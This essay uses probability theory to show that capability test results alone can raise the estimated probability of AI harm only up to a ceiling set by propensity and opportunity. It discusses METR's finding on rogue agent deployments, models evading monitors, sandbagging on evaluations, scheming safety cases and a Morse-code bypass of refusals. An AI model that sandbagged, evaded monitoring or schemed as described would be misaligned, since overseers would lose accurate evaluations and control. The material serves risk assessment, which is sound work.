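# Why evidence about one condition of AI danger can raise its probability only so far

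## Danger as capability, propensity and opportunity together

An AI system causes a severe harm only if it is able to, it or the person using it is disposed to, and circumstances let the attempt succeed. Many of the researchers and government bodies that assess AI risk divide the question this way, though their names for the parts differ. Test results that bear only on ability don't change the probability of the other two conditions, so they can't raise the probability of harm above the probability that both of those conditions hold.

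A hacking test from 2026 illustrates the division. In April, the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, and the British government's AI Security Institute tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the testers estimate that it would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that by May a newer version was finishing the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and had also solved a second simulation that no earlier model had solved.

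These scores alone do not show that the model is dangerous, because the testers had told it to attack and given it access to the network. The simulated company had no active defenders and little of the defensive software that real companies often run, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. The Institute could not tell from the test whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Outside the laboratory, somebody, or the model itself, would have to decide to attack, find a way in, and pick a target whose defences would not stop the attack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, makes the general point that better benchmark scores do not translate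 directly into harm, because harm also depends on people, particular targets and the wider environment.

### Danger and its conjuncts

Here, *danger* (D) means the event that a given AI system causes a specified severe harm, by a specified route, within a specified period. Danger requires capability, propensity and opportunity together. These three conditions are called *conjuncts*, the term in logic for the parts of an "and" statement. Their meanings depend on whether the system acts on its own or a person misuses it.

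| Conjunct | The system acts on its own | A person misuses the system |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (C) | The system can do what the harm requires | The system can enable this person to do what the harm requires |
| Propensity (P) | The system would attempt the harm if able and placed to do so | The person would attempt the harm if able and placed to do so |
| Opportunity (O) | The system has the access and permissions it needs, and the safeguards are too weak to stop it | The person can get at the system and at whatever else the plan needs, and the safeguards are too weak to stop the plan |

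For the arithmetic, D can stand for the same event as "C and P and O". An attempt may still fail through bad luck when all three conditions hold, so danger may be somewhat less probable than their conjunction, but never more probable.

The two columns differ in whose propensity matters. A model that obediently helps a criminal contributes to harm without having a bad disposition of its own. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes danger from misalignment (a model's failure to behave as its developers and users intended) because either can occur without the other. Propensity also does not require malice. A model may break rules while trying to be helpful, and P depends only on whether the model would take the harmful action.

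For misuse, much depends on who is using the AI system. CSIS pictures the harmful outcome as a gate and a person's resources as a ladder. A state or a trained expert already has many of the rungs, a novice has few, and an AI system adds some of the missing ones. For instance, it may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work itself. Whether a model can help make a pathogen therefore depends on whom it is helping and the step at which that person is stuck.

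Some conditions could fit in more than one row of the table. A model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests belongs under opportunity, even though it looks like a disposition of the model, because in misuse it acts as a safeguard between a willing person and the harm. Screening of orders for synthetic DNA belongs there too. The skill to carry out an experiment belongs under capability, since the question is whether the model can make up for the person's lack of it. Other allocations would also work, as long as each condition stays in one row. An analyst who counts the same barrier twice will underestimate the probability of danger.

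### From threat assessment

The idea that a threat needs several ingredients at once is much older than AI. Defence analysts know it as "threat equals capability times intent", and Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 article by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote:

Threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because capability and intent are multiplied, reducing either one to zero removes the perceived threat. If they were added, a heavily armed state with no hostile intent would still count as a threat. Singer, writing about Cold War disarmament, aimed to reduce capability by proposing that states transfer their weapons to the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat eventually disappeared because the hostile intent ended when the Soviet Union fell.

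Singer's formula is looser than a probability calculation. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being capable of some harm and a 50% chance of being disposed to it. Multiplying gives a 25% chance of both, which is correct if the two are independent. If the capable systems are exactly the ones disposed to harm, the chance is 50%. In every case, the chance of both is zero if either condition is certainly false, so refuting one condition is enough for safety.

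Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking Threat*, a doctoral thesis on intelligence analysis, shows that British and American agencies were using capability and intent together before Singer published the pair. Later writers often add a third factor. In the literature Vandepeer surveys, opportunity and vulnerability appear regularly, always alongside capability and intent. People who clear improvised bombs use a "threat triad" of intent, capability and opportunity, which appears in the *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, a manual from GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva. In Williams (2009), *Terrorist Threat Analysis*, the third factor is instead an adversary's authority to engage a specific target by a particular mode of attack. Detectives use a similar set of means, motive and opportunity, but mostly to find suspects for past crimes, whereas threat assessment concerns future harm.

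Vandepeer, the formula's most thorough critic, argues that it developed around clearly defined states, whose forces analysts could count and whose leaders they could watch. He considers it too simple for terrorist groups and other non-state actors, which may be ill-defined or unknown until they attack. This is a serious objection to how well anyone can estimate the factors, and it raises the question of what else analysts should look at, but it includes no example of an attack by someone who lacked the means or the will.

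### The same division in work on AI

AI researchers have adopted this division, sometimes explicitly citing its origins. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement that grew out of an international conference of AI scientists, separates capability tests, which identify the hazard, from propensity tests. To judge how likely the capabilities are to cause harm, it says, it is "necessary to assess the system's propensities to use them". It also cautions that current methods for either kind of test cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. One system consistently gave bomb-building instructions to people who asked in Morse code, and nobody discovered this until after its release.

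European regulation also pairs capability with propensity. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, the code's sources of systemic risk include capabilities, such as skill in offensive hacking, and propensities, such as lawlessness or misalignment with human intent. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of how well existing benchmarks cover the code, treats knowledge of software vulnerabilities as a first step toward a cyberattack, and as a risk when the model also has a propensity to use that knowledge destructively.

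Work on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, shows all three conditions most clearly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sorts the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether attempts could succeed, given the safeguards). It concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. METR expected this second finding to change within months. The definition of danger therefore has to name the harm and the period,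 because the same agents can meet all three conditions for one harm while lacking the capability for a larger one.

Assessors can also leave out a condition without noticing. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a safety argument for an example company, RobotCorp, with guidance on disloyal employees from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. According to the guidance, malign behaviour requires capability, opportunity and motivation. The RobotCorp argument covers capability and opportunity but includes little on motivation, without which the AI's covert sabotage might never happen.

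Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, came closest to Singer's arithmetic. Drawing on criminology, they scored 13 advanced models on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and ability to evade monitoring, and multiplied the three scores. They then tested the models in simulated scenarios where an agent could pursue a harmful objective without being detected by a monitor. The product of the scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). Gemini 3 Pro failed more often than GPT-5.2 despite similar capability, a difference Huang and colleagues link to monitoring evasion.

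The result is encouraging for the triad, but some of the success of multiplication comes from how the test was designed. Each scenario combined one motive, one capability and one form of evasion, and a run counted as a failure only if the agent both completed the harmful objective and escaped the monitor. Monitoring evasion is also only part of opportunity as defined above, because it is a skill of the model, while opportunity includes the permissions and safeguards that people put around the model.

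### Prior, posterior, odds and likelihood ratio

The *prior* is the probability that someone gives a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. Between them stands the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The calculation is easiest in *odds*, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then takes a simple form:

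Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 20% probability that a model can take over a well-defended corporate network. The model then passes a test that 80% of capable models and 8% of incapable ones would pass. The likelihood ratio is 80 / 8 = 10, so the odds rise tenfold, from 0.25 to 2.5. The new probability is 2.5 / (1 + 2.5), or about 71%.

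Counting models gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such models, 200 are capable, and 160 of these pass. Of the 800 incapable models, 64 pass. So 160 of the 224 models that pass are capable, or 71%. If the model had failed, the probability would have dropped to about 5%, because only 40 of the 776 models that fail are capable.

A high pass rate among capable models makes a test informative only if incapable models pass less often. When the simulated network has no defenders, as in The Last Ones, more models that could not beat a real security team will pass. If 40% of incapable models pass instead of 8%, the likelihood ratio falls to 2, and a pass raises the probability that a model is capable from 20% to only 33%. If capable and incapable models are equally likely to pass, the ratio is 1 and a pass leaves the probability unchanged. The AI Security Institute plans simulations with active monitoring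 and real-time incident response, which should make passing harder for models that could not beat such defences in practice.

Further evidence multiplies the odds in the same way. A second test with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the odds from 2.5 to 25 and the probability to about 96%, provided that its ratio is calculated given the first result. Two runs of the same simulation share its weaknesses, so the second run's ratio should usually be closer to 1. Enough good tests can still bring the analyst arbitrarily close to certainty that the model could take over the network. Whether it will do so also depends on P and O, and in a test like The Last Ones the testers themselves tell the model to attack and give it access.

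## Why evidence about one conjunct meets a ceiling

Even if we were certain that a model is capable, we would still be uncertain about P and O. So capability tests that give no information about P and O can raise the probability of danger only up to a *ceiling*, which is the probability of danger for a model that is certainly capable.

### The proof

In the formulas below, Pr(A | B) means the probability of A given B. *One-conjunct evidence* about capability is a result, E, that makes no difference to the probability of P and O for someone who already knows whether the system is capable. For a capable system, this means:

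Pr(P and O | C and E) = Pr(P and O | C)

The probability that several things all hold equals the probability of one of them, multiplied by the probability of the rest given that one. After the result E, therefore:

Pr(D | E) = Pr(C | E) × Pr(P and O | C and E)

By the definition of one-conjunct evidence, E drops out of the last factor:

Pr(D | E) = Pr(C | E) × Pr(P and O | C)

No probability is higher than 1, so putting 1 in place of Pr(C | E) gives the most that danger can reach:

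Pr(D | E) ≤ Pr(P and O | C)

The right-hand side is the ceiling. It doesn't contain E, so it stays the same whether E stands for one test or ten thousand, as long as the results together give no information about P and O beyond what they reveal about C.

If meeting both P and O is independent of C, the ceiling equals the prior probability of meeting both. The ceiling is higher than that prior if capable systems are more likely than incapable ones to meet both conditions, and lower if they are less likely.

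The definition of one-conjunct evidence can also run in the other direction:

Pr(E | C and P and O) = Pr(E | C)

In this form, a capable system is equally likely to produce the result whether it is dangerous or harmless. The Last Ones comes close to this, because the testers put the model on the network and tell it to attack. A capable model that would never attack on its own initiative, and that no criminal will ever get hold of, should pass about as often as one that will be used in a real attack. A pass can't help an analyst tell the two apart.

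### A worked example

The analyst in the earlier example gave a model a 20% probability of being able to take over a well-defended network. Suppose the analyst also thinks there is a 5% probability that P and O both hold over the next year, whether or not the model has that ability. The probability of danger then starts at 20% × 5% = 1%.

The model now passes three tests. As before, capable models pass each test 80% of the time and incapable ones 8%. Suppose the tests share no weaknesses, so that the likelihood ratio for capability remains 10 whatever the earlier results were. The table shows how many of a million such models are left after each test. "Harmless" here means only that P or O fails.

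| Tests passed | Dangerous | Capable but harmless | Incapable | Probability of capability | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 190,000 | 800,000 | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 8,000 | 152,000 | 64,000 | 71% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 6,400 | 121,600 | 5,120 | 96% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 5,120 | 97,280 | 410 | 99.6% | 4.98% |

The tests remove nearly all of the incapable models, but capable harmless models and dangerous ones pass at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays at 19 to 1. Once the incapable models are gone, 1 model in 20 is dangerous, and further tests of this kind cannot change that proportion. The first pass adds 2.6 percentage points to the probability of danger, the second adds 1.2, and the third adds less than 0.2. All later passes combined would add about 0.02.

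Applying the likelihood ratios to danger itself is an easy mistake to make. Danger starts at odds of 1 to 99, and three ratios of 10 multiply to 1,000, which would give odds of 1,000 to 99, or a probability of 91%. The first test alone would raise the probability of danger to 9.2%, already above the ceiling. Since danger requires both P and O, a 91% probability of danger implies at least a 91% probability that P and O both hold. That probability would have risen from 5% because of tests that carry no information about either condition.

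The error comes from using the wrong comparison group. The ratio of 10 compares capable models with incapable ones. A ratio for danger has to compare dangerous models with all other models, including 190,000 that are capable but harmless and pass as often as the dangerous ones. Of the 990,000 models that are not dangerous, 216,000 pass the first test, or about 21.8%. Dangerous models pass 80% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for danger is 80 / 21.8, or about 3.7.

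This ratio also shrinks from test to test. Among models that have passed once, about 59% of the harmless ones pass again, so the second test has a ratio of only 1.4 for danger. By the third test the ratio is 1.04. It shrinks because each pass makes it more likely that a harmless model is capable, and capable models will probably pass the next test too. The tests still detect capability as well as before. It is therefore a mistake to treat the three results as independent evidence about danger, even if they are independent evidence about capability.

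### The largest effect that capability evidence can have

Write c for the prior probability of capability and r for the ceiling, Pr(P and O | C). Suppose that capable systems produce some result with probability a and incapable systems with probability b. Dangerous systems are all capable, so they produce it with probability a as well. The systems that are not dangerous make up 1 − cr of the total. They consist of capable harmless systems, with a share of c(1 − r), and incapable systems, with a share of 1 − c. The likelihood ratio for danger is therefore:

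a(1 − cr) / [ac(1 − r) + b(1 − c)]

With a = 0.8, b = 0.08, c = 0.2 and r = 0.05, this gives the 3.7 of the first test. The best imaginable capability test is one that no incapable system can pass, so that b is zero. In that case a cancels out, which leaves the largest possible likelihood ratio for danger:

(1 − cr) / [c(1 − r)]

In the example, the maximum likelihood ratio for danger is 0.99 / 0.19, or about 5.2. The three tests together had a likelihood ratio of 1,000 for capability and 5.19 for danger, so they had nearly reached that maximum. Even a perfect test, with an infinite likelihood ratio for capability, would have a likelihood ratio of only about 5.2 for danger.

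The probability of danger itself has a simpler limit. It starts at cr and can rise at most to r, so capability evidence can multiply it by at most 1/c, which is 5 here. This factor depends only on how probable capability was beforehand. If an analyst already thinks capability is 90% likely, further proof can raise the probability of danger by at most about a ninth. If capability seemed only 1% likely, a convincing demonstration could make danger almost 100 times as probable. Capability results therefore matter most when the capability was in doubt, and a long run of passes on tasks that everyone expected the model to manage hardly matters.

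### The problem of irrelevant conjunction

Philosophers of science have studied the same structure for decades as the *problem of irrelevant conjunction*. On a simple account of evidence, an observation confirms any hypothesis that logically implies it. Newton's theory of gravity, together with some facts about the Moon, implies that there are tides, so the tides confirm the theory. But "Newton's theory is true and there is life on Mars" also implies the tides, so on this account the tides confirm that claim too, although they have nothing to do with life on Mars.

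Bayesians define confirmation differently: evidence confirms a claim if it raises the claim's probability. This doesn't remove the difficulty. As Fitelson, in *Putting the Irrelevance Back Into the Problem of Irrelevant Conjunction*, points out, a hypothesis that implies the evidence still shares its support with whatever anyone attaches to it. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, then gave a general treatment that also covers evidence the hypothesis only makes more likely. They call X an irrelevant conjunct to a hypothesis H, with respect to evidence E, when

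Pr(E | H and X) = Pr(E | H)

If H is capability and X is "P and O", this is the condition for one-conjunct evidence.

Fitelson's earlier solution required X to be independent of the hypothesis, of the evidence and of the two combined. Hawthorne and Fitelson use a coin to show why this is too strict. In their example, H is "the coin is fair", X is "the second toss will be heads" and E is "the first toss is heads". Whether the coin is fair affects the probability that the second toss will be heads, so H and X are not independent. But once we know that the coin is fair, the first toss gives no information about the second. Similarly, the ceiling still holds if capability is related to propensity or opportunity, as long as the test result adds no information about them once the capability is known.

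Their two theorems describe what happens to the conjunction. If E confirms H and X is an irrelevant conjunct, then E also confirms "H and X". Passing a capability test really does make danger more probable, as the rise from 1% to 4.98% shows. How strongly it confirms danger depends on the measure. Hawthorne and Fitelson compare three measures that are common in the literature, and for the three tests together these give:

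| Measure of confirmation | For capability | For danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio (posterior divided by prior) | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| Difference (posterior minus prior) | 79.6 points | 3.98 points |
| Likelihood ratio | 1,000 | 5.2 |

On the ratio measure, the evidence confirms danger as strongly as capability. Danger is 5% as probable as capability both before and after the tests, so both probabilities rise by the same factor. On the difference measure, the increase for the conjunction always equals the increase for H multiplied by Pr(X | H). Here, that is 5% of 79.6 points. The likelihood ratio is lower for danger because its comparison group includes capable but harmless models. Hawthorne and Fitelson prove that the difference and the likelihood ratio are always smaller for the conjunction than for H alone, unless X is certain given H. They also report that Fitelson's earlier work found strong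 grounds for preferring the likelihood ratio.

For anyone assessing AI risk, the disagreement matters mostly for how results are reported. "The tests made danger five times as probable" and "the tests raised the probability of danger by four percentage points" are both correct, but a reader could easily take them for different findings. The posterior is 4.98% in either case. The ceiling limits the posterior, so it holds whichever measure an analyst prefers.

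*Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* argues that appealing to a smaller degree of confirmation does not solve the philosophical problem, because such solutions fail on some measures and only "soften the impact" of the clash with intuition. It concludes instead that the intuition is wrong, and that evidence for part of a claim does support the whole. The ceiling is compatible with this view, since the tests do raise the probability of danger.

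A small increase in probability can come from weak evidence for the whole claim or from strong evidence for one part of it, and the difference matters in practice as evidence accumulates. Suppose that, instead of a capability test result, the analyst receives a report that is 3.7 times as probable for a dangerous model as for any harmless one, capable or not. The report raises the probability of danger from 1% to 3.6%, just as the first capability test did. Three independent reports of this kind would raise it to about 33%, and thirty would make danger almost certain, whereas three capability tests raise it to only 4.98% and thirty to 5%.

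An analyst can tell these cases apart by checking each part of the claim separately. In the running example, the tests raise the probability of capability from 20% to 99.6% and leave P and O at 5%. A conjunction cannot be more probable than its least probable part, so evidence can bring it close to certainty only if it brings every part close to certainty.

### Whether enough evidence washes out the prior

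A Bayesian might object that the 5% is only somebody's starting opinion, and that starting opinions stop mattering with enough evidence. Some theorems support this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, as evidence accumulates, the probabilities of false hypotheses will very probably approach 0, and the probability of a true one may approach 1. According to *Essays on Learning and Induction*, two Bayesians whose priors assign probability zero to the same events are both certain that their opinions will merge as they gather shared information, because the differences between their priors "wash out".

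The objection fails because a pass on a capability test is equally probable whether the model is capable and dangerous or capable and harmless. Each pass multiplies the odds between these two hypotheses by 1, so the odds remain at 1 to 19 after any number of passes. The tests do outweigh the prior for capability. An analyst who had started at 2% instead of 20% would be at 95% after the same three passes.

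Shared evidence of this kind can even create a disagreement. Suppose a colleague gives the model only a 2% probability of being capable, but a 50% probability that P and O hold. The colleague's probability of danger is 2% × 50% = 1%, the same as the analyst's. Both then see the model pass the three tests. The analyst's probability that the model is capable rises to 99.6% and the colleague's to 95%, so they now nearly agree about capability. But the analyst's probability of danger is 4.98%, and the colleague's is about 48%. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake. They had agreed about danger only because their disagreement about capability offset their disagreement about P and O, and the tests nearly eliminated the first but left the second unchanged.

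Nielsen and Stewart show in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that the opinions of ideally rational agents can move further apart, or polarise, even when the agents share an infinite and increasing stream of evidence. In the example here, this can happen because no result in the stream bears on whether anyone would use the capability or whether safeguards would stop them.

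Evidence that distinguishes dangerous models from capable harmless ones can quickly raise the probability of danger well above 5%, even if each piece is weak. If the analyst is already sure of the capability, and each observation is twice as probable from a dangerous model as from a capable harmless one, ten independent observations multiply the odds of danger by 1,024. This raises the probability from 5% to about 98%.

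### Whether the estimate of P and O is too low

A more serious objection is that the 5% may itself be too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI risk, has named a *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone breaks an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a number that is much too small. If an analyst estimated P and O this way, the ceiling will also be too low, and the proof will make it seem more reliable than it is.

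The blogger jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's argument that people often multiply the plain probabilities of the steps, when they should ask how probable each step is given that all the earlier ones have happened. Even people who know this, he says, find it hard to imagine how much the earlier steps would change their beliefs. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages using his existing model of Trump, instead of imagining what he would believe after watching Trump win the earlier ones. He adds that people also overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome, and that because they tend to give middling probabilities, a long enough list of steps can "drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero".

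An analyst can easily arrive at a figure like 5% by dividing P and O into several requirements and multiplying their probabilities. For example, someone might have to want to attack, choose this model, get access to it, get past its refusals, escape the provider's monitoring and find a suitable target. If each of these six requirements has a 60% probability and they are independent, the product is 4.7%. But they are probably linked, because a person determined and skilled enough to meet the first few is more likely to meet the rest. If the first has a 60% probability and each of the other five has a 90% probability once the earlier ones are met, the product is 35%, and the ceiling is more than seven times as high.

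Joseph Carlsmith took these problems seriously in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report on the chance that AI systems seeking power against human wishes cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His argument has six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI systems that plan and understand how power works | 65% |
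| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause very great damage, such as more than $1 trillion | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

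The product of the six probabilities is about 5%. To check whether the number of premises affected the result, Carlsmith restated the argument with three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is weak protection against bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six. With low and high estimates for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022, a year after first publishing the report, he added a note that his overall estimate was now above 10%.

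The same ceiling applies to Carlsmith's figures. His first premise is roughly a claim about what developers will be able to build. If it became certain and the other five premises stayed the same, the product would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%, and no evidence about that premise alone could raise it further. To reach more than 10%, he had to raise his estimate of at least one other premise or allow more for catastrophes that don't fit the six premises. He had always counted those catastrophes separately, adding a percentage point or two.

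A more recent dispute shows how either side can misuse this kind of reasoning. A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and estimated the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. The reviewer got this figure by multiplying the probabilities that things go wrong at each of five stages (90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%), and noted that even five stages at 90% each would give only 59%. The reviewer answered the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy by saying that each stage explicitly assumed the earlier ones, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply.

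Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that saying "this assumes the earlier stages" does not ensure that anyone has really imagined a world where those stages have happened. He also showed that dividing a claim into stages can raise the estimated risk. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and someone gives each year a reasonable-sounding 99%. The chance of surviving all hundred is then 37%, and the chance of extinction is 63%. Moderate guesses for each stage make whichever outcome the analyst has divided, here survival, look unlikely.

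None of this makes multiplication wrong. jefftk, whose estimate of the odds of being revived after cryonic freezing was one of Yudkowsky's examples, defends the method. Businesses routinely estimate how many customers will complete a purchase by multiplying the rates for each step, and he says that this works much better than guessing the total. He concedes that the method needs checking, since his own first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they implied a 75% chance of failure from those problems. Carlsmith adds that squeezing an argument into very few premises can hide how much it assumes, and that some events really do require many things to be true, as danger does under the definition used here.

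The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a particular estimate of r, but the proof holds for any value of r. The proof also doesn't require dividing P and O into steps. An analyst needs only r, the probability of the harm within the year if this model were certainly capable, and can estimate it by direct judgement, from the record of similar technologies or as a product of stages. If these methods give very different estimates, the analyst should report the range. The table shows how much depends on r, with the probability of capability starting at 20% throughout.

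| r, the ceiling | Danger before the tests | Danger after three passes | Largest likelihood ratio for danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02% | 0.0996% | 5.0 |
| 0.05 | 1% | 4.98% | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 49.8% | 9.0 |

After the same three tests, the probability of danger is about one in a thousand in the top row and about one in two in the bottom row. Capability evidence multiplies this probability by at most 5 in any row, while the choice of r changes it by a factor of 500. An analyst who gives the top and bottom rows equal weight should use the average of their ceilings, about 25%. More capability tests won't help the analyst choose between the rows, because a pass is equally probable in both.

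An analyst who had settled on 5% sometimes finds that number hard to believe after seeing a model pass a hard test. The test may have carried some information about P or O, in which case it was not one-conjunct evidence. Or 5% may have been a poor estimate from the start, because the analyst had never properly imagined a world in which the model was capable. Yudkowsky's point about imagined stages suggests that this second mistake is common. Either way, the analyst should revise the estimate of P and O openly and give the reason, so that others can check whether the reason has anything to do with the test score.

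## Why refuting one conjunct is enough

Every dangerous model is a capable one, so dangerous models can never outnumber capable models. If only 1 model in 1,000 can take over a well-defended network, at most 1 in 1,000 will do it, however many people want to attack and however weak the safeguards are. The same reasoning applies to P and O, so danger is never more probable than its least probable conjunct:

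Pr(D) ≤ the smallest of Pr(C), Pr(P) and Pr(O)

This *minimum bound* holds whether or not the conjuncts are independent. Suppose C has a probability of 0.1%, and P and O have 50% each. If the three are independent, the probability of danger is 0.025%. If every capable model is also one that somebody would use for an attack and that could get past the safeguards, the probability is 0.1%, which is the highest it can be.

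The ceiling on confirmation depends on an estimate of r, the probability that a capable model meets P and O, and it applies only to evidence about one conjunct. The minimum bound doesn't depend on r and holds for any evidence. Analysts who put r at 0.001 and at 0.5 must both accept that the probability of danger is at most 0.1% once they accept that the probability of capability is at most 0.1%, even if the evidence against capability also bears on P and O.

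Evidence against a condition can therefore bring together estimates of danger that evidence for it would drive apart. In the earlier example, after three passes the analyst put the probability of danger at about 5% and the colleague put it at about 48%. If equally strong evidence had counted against the capability, both estimates would have ended at about 0.001%.

Evidence against capability also changes the probability of danger by a larger factor than equally strong evidence for it. A likelihood ratio of 250 in favour of capability raises the probability of capability from 20% to 98.4%, and that of danger from 1% to 4.9%, a factor of about 5. A ratio of 250 against capability lowers the probability of capability to 0.1%, and that of danger to 0.005%, a factor of about 200.

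### What a decisive refutation costs

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability that an AI system causes a catastrophe while it is in use. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% probability that the system has a dangerous capability and tries to reach 0.1% using evidence about that capability alone. The odds must fall from 0.25 to about 0.001, which takes evidence 250 times more probable if the capability is absent than if it is present. Such evidence is hard to get. Even if incapable models always fail a test, a single failure is strong enough only if capable models fail no more than 0.4% of the time.

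Several ordinary tests can have the same effect if their errors are independent. Suppose that models with the capability fail each test 10% of the time and models without it fail 95% of the time. Each failure then has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 against the capability. Three failures have a combined ratio of 857, which lowers the probability of capability to about 0.03%.

The tests may also share a weakness. The testers may use the same clumsy prompts throughout, or the tasks may all leave out something that matters in a real attack. The model may also be *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing worse than it can. Suppose 3% of capable models underperform on every test for reasons like these, while each test still misses 10% of capable models overall.

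| Tests failed | Probability of capability, independent errors | Probability of capability, 3% underperform on every test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0.28% | 0.96% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.88% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.91% |

Of a million such models, 200,000 are capable, and 6,000 of these underperform on everything. All 6,000 fail the first three tests, along with about 70 other capable models and 686,000 incapable ones. A fourth failure slightly raises the probability that a remaining model is capable, because incapable models sometimes pass by accident and the 6,000 never do. Even if incapable models never passed, no number of these tests could bring that probability below about 0.74%. To reach 0.1%, the analyst would need grounds for thinking that fewer than 0.4% of capable models underperform on everything.

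A different kind of test helps more than another test of the same kind. Clymer and colleagues regard fine-tuning (further training) on demonstrations of the task as the best way to bring out a hidden ability. However, if a model still fails after fine-tuning, that is strong evidence only about the strategies demonstrated. If fine-tuning exposed two thirds of the models that underperform on every other test, the lowest achievable probability would drop from 0.74% to 0.25%.

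Shared misses also affect what an analyst should believe about P. Almost all the capable models that remain after three failures underperform everywhere. If they do so to conceal their abilities, they are probably more likely than other capable models to attempt harm. The analyst's 5% for P and O would then be too low for them, and multiplying 0.88% by 5% would understate the probability of danger. The minimum bound still holds, so that probability is at most 0.88%.

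### Inability arguments

An *inability argument* is an argument that a system is safe because it lacks a capability the harm requires. Clymer and colleagues describe it as one of four kinds of argument developers could use in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Inability arguments concern capability, control arguments concern opportunity, and trustworthiness arguments concern propensity. Deference arguments rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved at least as credible as human experts.

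Clymer and colleagues' inability argument has six parts. A red team, playing the attackers, lists ways that a user or the system itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted them. The team designs proxy tasks that a system would need to pass to be able to carry out these strategies. The developers fine-tune the system on the tasks and find that it still fails. They also have to show that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if it existed, that the system won't gain the ability while in use, and that the red team is nearly as good at finding strategies as real attackers. The last claim is hard to defend because attackers can combine a model with other software in ways that no red team will think of.

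The argument assumes that somebody will try (P) and that there are no safeguards (O), so nobody has to estimate either. But all six parts of the argument have to be right. If each is independently 95% likely to be right, the whole argument is only 74% likely to hold. If the tests give no evidence about capability whenever a part is wrong, the analyst returns to the original estimate of 20% in the other 26% of cases, which leaves a probability of about 5% that the model is capable.

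Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, apply the same approach to AI systems that covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. They write the risk as a product:

Pr(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = Pr(AI can scheme) × Pr(AI will scheme | AI can scheme) × Pr(unacceptable outcome | AI will scheme)

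A developer can make this product small by making any one factor small. Balesni and colleagues suggest arguing that the system cannot scheme, that it could not do serious harm by scheming even without safeguards, or that safeguards would stop it. They decline to rest a safety case mainly on the product's middle factor, whether a system that could scheme would do so, because they consider the science of alignment too immature. They also warn that numerical estimates would very likely be miscalibrated, and that nobody has yet confidently met many of the assumptions behind these arguments.

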